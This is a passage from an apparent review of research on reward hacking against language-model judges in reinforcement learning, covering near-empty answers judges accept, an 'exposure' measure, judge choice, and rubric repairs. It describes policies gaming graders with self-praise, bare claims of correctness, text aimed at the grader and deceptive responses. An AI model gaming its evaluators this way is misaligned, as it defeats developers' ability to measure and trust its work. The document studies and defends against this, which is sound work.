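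The odds ratio measures whether the feature appeared more often in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means it did. Within each task, the policy exploited features with a higher ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training for quality makes such features more common before the bonus has had much effect. The evidence is thin, with only three features per task, and the pattern doesn't hold across tasks in runs with a smaller bonus of 0.3. In those runs, the word feature on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format feature on instructions (0.79 against 0.88), yet the policy exploited it sooner, at step 133 rather than 316. How often the policy used each feature at the start may matter as much. Wang and colleagues point to rarity to explain why the policy didn't exploit tone on instructions or format on HealthBench.

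Once exploitation began, its speed seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to write. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rewarded words every time and self-praise in 95% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

### Finding the starting point in training logs

A developer normally has no separate record of the bias, so Wang and colleagues built a detector that works without one. The detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards saved during training. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows the search to the steps where it became common.

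Running on Qwen3.5-plus, the agent placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. Its errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 for a general-purpose coding agent using the same model. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the exploitation in three runs. An analysis with the new agent cost about five cents.

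All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent was less reliable at explaining exploitation than at timing it. In the HealthBench run that rewarded a warm tone, for instance, it attributed the exploitation to responses padded with commentary about the answer. A developer would therefore have to read the flagged responses before changing the judge or the rubric.

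### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Some naturally occurring flaws in judges are much cruder than favoring warm wishes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were the same short heading, which introduced reasoning but had none after it. Nearly all the other responses were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

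Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five datasets. Four were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic openings in various languages. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
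| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The rates behind these averages differ widely between datasets. GPT-4o accepted a blank answer on 35.9% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but on only 9.4% of questions from a mixture of academic subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted blanks on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, and on none of the mixed-subject questions. GPT-4o's highest rate, 53.6%, was for a sentence that only promises a solution.

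The judges made these errors even though their prompts contained the correct answer and instructions to reject anything unclear or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model may solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution with the reference, giving too little attention to the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could not solve it, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, which the judge often needs to see anyway to assess the response.

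Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five replies gave mixed results. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on the mixed-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They added 20,000 bad responses to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. To make the bad responses, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it as incorrect. Such a sentence usually restates the task without solving any of it. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added examples.

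The seven-billion-parameter judge then accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at most. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted them at most 5.4% of the time. Neither judge became too strict to be useful. On ordinary responses, the smaller judge agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o.

Most of the improvement probably came from the original data. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same seven-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 responses alone, already averaged 1.1%, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning. The added sentences mainly helped with the worst cases, lowering the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges on ten fixed answers and did not train a policy against them. The results are encouraging, but a policy in training produces thousands of responses beyond those chosen for the test.

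### How newer judges fare

A newer model is not necessarily a safer judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of degenerate answer on 471 maths problems, using one example of each kind. The kinds included symbols, empty openings, random characters, bare claims to be correct and text written to look like instructions to the grader. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of the problems, although its prompt left out the question and told it to reject nonsense. It accepted each of the other kinds on at most 3.2% of the problems. With the same prompt, Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5%.

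Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and a different prompt could change either result. The commercial models Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Lyu and colleagues tested only open models, so neither study shows how the leading commercial judges of 2026 would perform.

Testing a judge with a short list of known tricks can also miss its worst flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for triggers among the tokens a judge was likely to produce. The triggers it found raised false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, since a policy may never write the trigger tokens. But in the same study, five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

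### Exposure

An audit of the judge shows which bad answers it accepts, but the policy also has to write them. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it.

This is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern can expect to collect in each step at the start of training. In one run, the policy wrote two kinds of bad answer. In 2.13% of its responses it claimed special authority for its answer, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. In 0.59% it asserted without any working that the answer could be proved, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. Each step used 256 responses, so the exposures were

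- claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33
- claim of proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.36.

The claim of proof fooled the judge more easily, but the claim of authority earned rewards more than twice as often. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. A formula fitted to earlier runs had predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers. At first, the 14 patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by degenerate ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between three versions of the policy. This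 let them change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing the judge's false-positive rate for it.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, including three runs with an unseeded policy. A hidden answer checker identified which responses were correct, but only the judge gave rewards. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

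Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the policy's most frequent pattern came first in only two. In five runs, the pattern that came first led on neither measure. The 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. The researchers also ran six tests with only two planted patterns each, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six.

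The false-positive rate is still informative. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure scores an exploited pattern higher than an unexploited one, where guessing would give 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and the policy's frequency 0.847. The judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers scored 0.379, worse than guessing. The table shows why, using the hard problems for the four judges in the main comparison.

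| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |

R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of the first judge that other researchers fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning made it better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting some empty ones. It accepted a single symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Such a flaw barely affects the results of ordinary accuracy tests because real attempts are almost never a single symbol.

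A judge's glaring flaw can also go unexploited. In one run against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the symbol that this judge so often accepted made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples. If the policy wrote the symbol at that rate, the symbol's exposure would be about 0.65, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation in this run, and none occurred.

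### Why hard prompts magnify a false acceptance

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

GRPO's group comparison explains much of this. When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on how many of the eight responses the judge accepts.

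| Responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

On a hard problem, a degenerate answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts. It then gets the largest possible advantage, while a failed attempt at the same trick receives only a small penalty. On an easy problem, most genuine attempts also receive the reward, so a successful trick gains little and a failed one receives a heavy penalty.

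Averaging over successes and failures gives

average advantage of a pattern = (f − q) / √(q × (1 − q)),

where f is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern and q is the share of all responses that it accepts. For the claim of authority, f is 0.61. If the judge accepts 22% of responses, as it did on hard problems at the start of that run, the average advantage is +0.94. If it accepts 64%, a typical figure for the easy problems, the average is −0.06. The same trick is then slightly worse than an ordinary attempt, and training has no reason to reinforce it.

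Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of degenerate answers in both the hard and easy sets, averaged over patterns and judges, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but that would not remove the difference either. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer would still receive about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. However, the two sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Avoiding hard prompts to fix the problem would also remove the ones on which the policy has the most to learn.

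### Beyond the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it can't predict everything that follows. In six runs, a second pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the first pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still spread. Removing one flaw may also just lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, exploitation of another pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

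The experiments used one small policy, 300 training steps, planted patterns and maths problems with reference answers. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, so we can't tell from this study how often these patterns would emerge naturally. Planting isn't always necessary, since the seven-billion-parameter policy used by Zhao and colleagues collapsed without it. An empty opening is close to what a model already writes when it begins a solution.

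With rubric rewards, which Lyu and colleagues did not test, a false acceptance usually adds a few points to an otherwise reasonable response. Undeserved credit accumulated in this less conspicuous way in the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. A developer could still estimate exposure to a known weakness, such as giving credit for a warning the response only hints at, by sampling responses from the starting policy and having a stronger judge check the credits. But both parts of the estimate can change as the responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

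## How the choice of judge changes the trained model

To measure a judge's influence on training, researchers can train the same policy on the same prompts several times, changing only the judge. They also need a separate measure of quality, such as a stronger judge or an answer key, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge used in training.

### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the rubrics, the judge's prompt and the training settings the same. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with their reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) much more often than GPT-4o-mini had. Every 25 steps, the panel graded the policy's responses to 300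 test prompts, but these grades never counted towards the reward.

To separate real improvement from exploitation of the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but did not accept at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

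Suppose the judge newly accepts four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 3 and one of those with weight 2. The rate is (3 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 5/12, or 42%. The measure is cautious because credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects the criterion.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
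| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On medical prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In repeats of this run with larger Qwen2.5 policies (14 and 32 billion parameters), the policies received higher rewards from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

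The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes ordinary mistakes will credit some unmet criteria even if the policy never adapts to it. If the untrained policy meets about 30% of its criteria, GPT-OSS-120B's error rates before training imply that about 15% of the credits it gave in medicine and 17% in science were wrong. Those figures are close to its exploitation rates, so the policy may have learned little about that judge's weaknesses. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives about 31% and 44%, but its exploitation rates ended far higher. The comparison is rough because newly credited criteria are probably harder to judge than most.

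The main policy was trained only once for each combination of subject and judge. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o-mini does not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this reasoning from the effect of the judges' difference in accuracy.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three types.

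One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The table gives invented examples of text that a judge might wrongly accept as meeting this criterion.

| Type of failure | Share | Text that a judge might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
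| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "The blood changes in several ways during pregnancy." |

In most failures of the first type, the response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. These cases made up 32.9% of all wrong credits, even though the judge's prompt requires a response to satisfy every part of a criterion. The prompt also put all the criteria in one call, which probably wasn't the main cause of these errors, though it can make a weak judge more lenient. In another test, grading each criterion separately changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

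GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect a basic limitation of rubric grading, not the weaknesses of one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure and not its subject matter. If a judge accepted a false medical claim because it lacked medical knowledge, GPT-5.4 would still have given a structural reason.

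### Choosing when to stop

The weak judge was useful for part of the training. The researchers tested both medical policies every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

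At step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge had improved 88% as much as the other policy. Its score then fell, while the other policy's score rose slightly and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weak judge's policy had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their own scores is about 19%.

A developer could keep the best checkpoint, but can't identify it from the training reward, which peaked at or just before the final checkpoint in all four runs. The panel's grades do identify it, but having three leading models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

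The gap measures how differently the policy writes when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its system prompt. The software then calculates how probable the same policy finds these responses with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

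Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero.

Responses written with the rubric set a high standard for the policy's ordinary responses. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored the responses written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint tested, while the ordinary responses never scored above 0.38. The model scored 0.75 with the rubric before any training, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed.

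Within each run, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap stopped closing midway through training with the weak judge and kept closing with the strong one. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, picking the checkpoint with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward across the three policy sizes, while picking the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit was modest because the panel's reward did not fall far after its peak.

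The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that those criteria are the wrong ones, because the target responses follow the same rubric.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's responses to 500 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

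The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy had learned to include more, and its average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics encouraged longer responses because about 90% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Less than 9% depends on whether the response is free of errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content,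 down from 51.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can satisfy many of those criteria with a stock sentence.

Longer responses also contained more false claims. But for a given prompt, the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how many of the "contain this" criteria the response met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training with different rubrics.

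A more accurate judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric, because it still scores only the criteria in the rubric. Suppose a rubric lists ten equally weighted facts. One response states six of them and nothing false, while another states eight but also makes two false claims that no criterion covers. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would score them 0.6 and 0.8, so training would reinforce the response with the false claims. A less accurate judge might sometimes reverse that order by accident, so a better judge would make the wrong preference more consistent.

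Overall quality, as measured by the rubric-free ratings, still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 compared with 1.65 in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

These results depend partly on the rubric-free prompt. Under this prompt, the judge must give separate ratings for conciseness and relevance, both of which penalise padding. It must also score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Without that instruction, the judge might have favoured the untrained model less. The study did not include human comparisons of the responses.

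On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. Those rubrics cannot explain the rubric-free ratings, since the judges did not see them and the policy did not train on them. The more likely reason is that the policy's responses to these prompts became only 1.7 times as long.

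### Larger judges and reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues compared judges that all learned the same standard. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and used its ratings from 0 to 9 to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a rating immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, were trained on the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before giving a rating. The team then trained policies from three starting models for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge rated their responses to 1,000 new prompts.

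All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in their training, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and generally allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

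Policies still learned to exploit the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge when it graded with rubrics. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both during fine-tuning and when grading the policy. The rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), and from 87.8 to 89.7 after. In this experiment the judge gave one overall rating, so the result may not apply to judges that give a separate verdict on each criterion.

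| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Did policies end with high reference scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Yes |

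Agreement was a poor predictor of how well the trained policies did. The reference judge gave low ratings to policies trained with the highest-agreement judge in the table and high ratings to policies trained with a four-billion-parameter judge that had lower agreement. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 existing responses from a mixture of models, and those responses may have little in common with what a policy writes after hundreds of training steps.

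Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the judge's reasoning, training three versions of the eight-billion-parameter judge that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed the most reward hacking, and those trained with the 982-token judge received the highest reference scores.

However, policies trained with the reasoning judges got their high scores from the reference judge, and in some cases on the Arena-Hard benchmark, by writing deceptive responses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the non-reasoning judges failed, but it does not show that the reasoning judges trained better policies.

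Policies also exploited the judges that learned to reason without the reference judge's examples, but the reference judge gave those policies' responses low scores. One possible explanation is that a judge that learns from another model's reasoning inherits some of its weaknesses, so a response that wrongly gets a high score from one also gets a high score from the other. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

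### Judge size within and across families

On maths problems, an answer key can show whether a policy has really improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

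The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points on average in any of the 12 pairings, and it fell sharply with several judges. The table covers the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the problems before reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy before training | Fooled fraction | Answers accepted, step 0 to 150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
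|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 0.98 | 68% to 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 0.82 | 57% to 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0.37 | 47% to 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 0.83 | 60% to 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 0.67 | 60% to 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 0.99 | 62% to 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 0.85 | 59% to 94% | 21% |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The fooled fraction, calculated over steps 101 to 150, is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them.

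Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but across families, size did not reliably predict how much a judge was fooled. The three judges with seven or eight billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and OLMo-2-7B did no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Ranking accuracy before training was more informative. It correlated with the fooled fraction at −0.69 over the 12 pairings, though the 95% interval was wide (−0.94 to −0.14).

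Wang's policies mostly wrote fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and the ranking test measures how well a judge spots such mistakes. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the policies exploited the judge with degenerate answers. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation.

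Wang also tested whether a judge is safer when it is much more capable than the policy. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the greater advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. That counts against the idea, but 12 pairings are too few to rule it out. Wang cites related creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, where the judge's size mattered most even when the judge was already far larger than the policy.

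A control run with the answer key as the reward helps separate the judges' effect from the limits of the training method. The larger policy gained 5.4 points in this run, so the judges were responsible for its failure to improve when they supplied the rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. For that policy, the judges explain the drops in accuracy but may not explain the lack of improvement.

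Training logs could also have overstated progress. The policy samples its answers at random during training, and the accuracy of these samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy on new problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but its accuracy at a temperature of zero rose by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. So the policy was mostly learning to give more consistently the answer it was already most likely to give.

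Wang's policies and judges were all small, and none of the judges reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the figures and numbers.

Larger judges may also bring diminishing returns. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to collect facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The network, which is not a language model, learned from scratch using rewards from a language model judge. The judge gave 1 if the collected facts were enough to infer the target statement, 0.5 if they were only relevant and 0 otherwise.

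When the training was repeated with Mistral judges of 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters, the smallest judge gave the highest rewards and the largest gave the lowest. Each trained network was then tested on 150 questions. One language model answered them using the facts the network had found, and another graded the answers. The network trained with the smallest judge scored below the 0.673 of an ordinary search method. The one trained with the middle-sized judge scored 0.697, and the one trained with the largest scored only slightly higher.

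A developer who chose the judge by average reward would have picked the worst one. The evidence that gains level off is weaker. The difference between 0.673 and 0.697 is fewer than four questions out of 150, and the grader was another Mistral model. The paper also suggests that the automatically built graphs often lacked the evidence needed to support a fact, so the task may have left little room for improvement.

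### What a reference judge can prove

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training judge, and their panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the new credits it gave. Liu and colleagues used the same model's ratings to define quality. A reference judge may be better than the training judge and still make many mistakes.

If the training judge's scores keep rising while a stronger judge's scores fall, the policy has probably found something that only the training judge overrates. The judges could instead have different standards, but that is less likely when both use the same rubric. A rise in both scores is harder to interpret, because the policy may have improved or may have found a weakness that the judges share.

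Using another judge helps only if its mistakes are reasonably independent of the first judge's. In the study by Liu and colleagues, success on Arena-Hard may not be separate confirmation, even though that benchmark used a different judge, GPT-4.1, and pairwise judging. GPT-4.1 comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-OSS-120B, which the reasoning judges had learned from. Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three companies, which makes shared mistakes less likely. But they checked the panel against human experts only on answers from older GPT-4 models, so its accuracy on the trained policies' long responses is unknown.

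A second judge can also leave the result uncertain. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe software for rubric grading and test it in a short run that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion separately, at a cost of about $12 for 50 steps. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, and the responses became a third shorter, so rubric training does not always make a policy more verbose.

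Rao and Callison-Burch chose step 25 because it scored best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They then generated new responses from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.243). Some of the original gain may have been specific to Gemini's grading, but the new responses could also have differed by chance. Grading the same responses with both judges would have separated these explanations.

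Changing the judge model does not fix flaws in the rubric. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three panel models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but reversed that preference when it was removed. A fourth model with the same rubric would probably have preferred the trained policy too, but its agreement would have been little evidence that the answers were better for patients.

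## Checks and countermeasures

Some countermeasures repair the rubric itself. Others change how the software turns verdicts into a reward, or what does the grading.

### Repairing the rubric

The simplest fix is to add a criterion against an exploit that has already appeared. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments the policy added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The team then added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the response to be free of odd artefacts such as long self-evaluation, and one requiring it to be complete, with no final sentence cut off.

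These criteria strongly affect the reward because a response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single sentence of self-praise can therefore reduce the reward to 0. With a fractional reward and 30 equally weighted criteria, the same sentence would lower the reward by only 1/30, and the policy would still gain overall if the praise earned it credit on two other criteria.

He and colleagues report that the new criteria solved the problem and that the artefacts returned when they removed the criteria, but they give no rates. The extra cost per grade is tiny. However, the method covers only exploits that someone has noticed, and it relies on the judge to recognise praise as a fault even though praise can mislead the judge.

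Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for exploits before training begins. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion while failing the task. If the judge gives it full marks, a second model call, which receives neither the rubric nor the grades, assesses whether the claimed flaw is real and serious. A third call then edits the rubric. The edit is kept only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing call approves the change. In one example, the rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also puts Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

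The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted edit. The researchers measured the benefit by checking how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine test sets.

| Rubric | Better response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Edited after the attacker only described possible flaws | 71.7% |
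| Edited using responses with no deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| Strongest competing method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. The repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons after GRPO training, but the size of the benefit varied. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% after training on repaired rubrics and 18.2% after training on the direct ones. Qwen3-4B's win rates were 42.4% and 41.7%.

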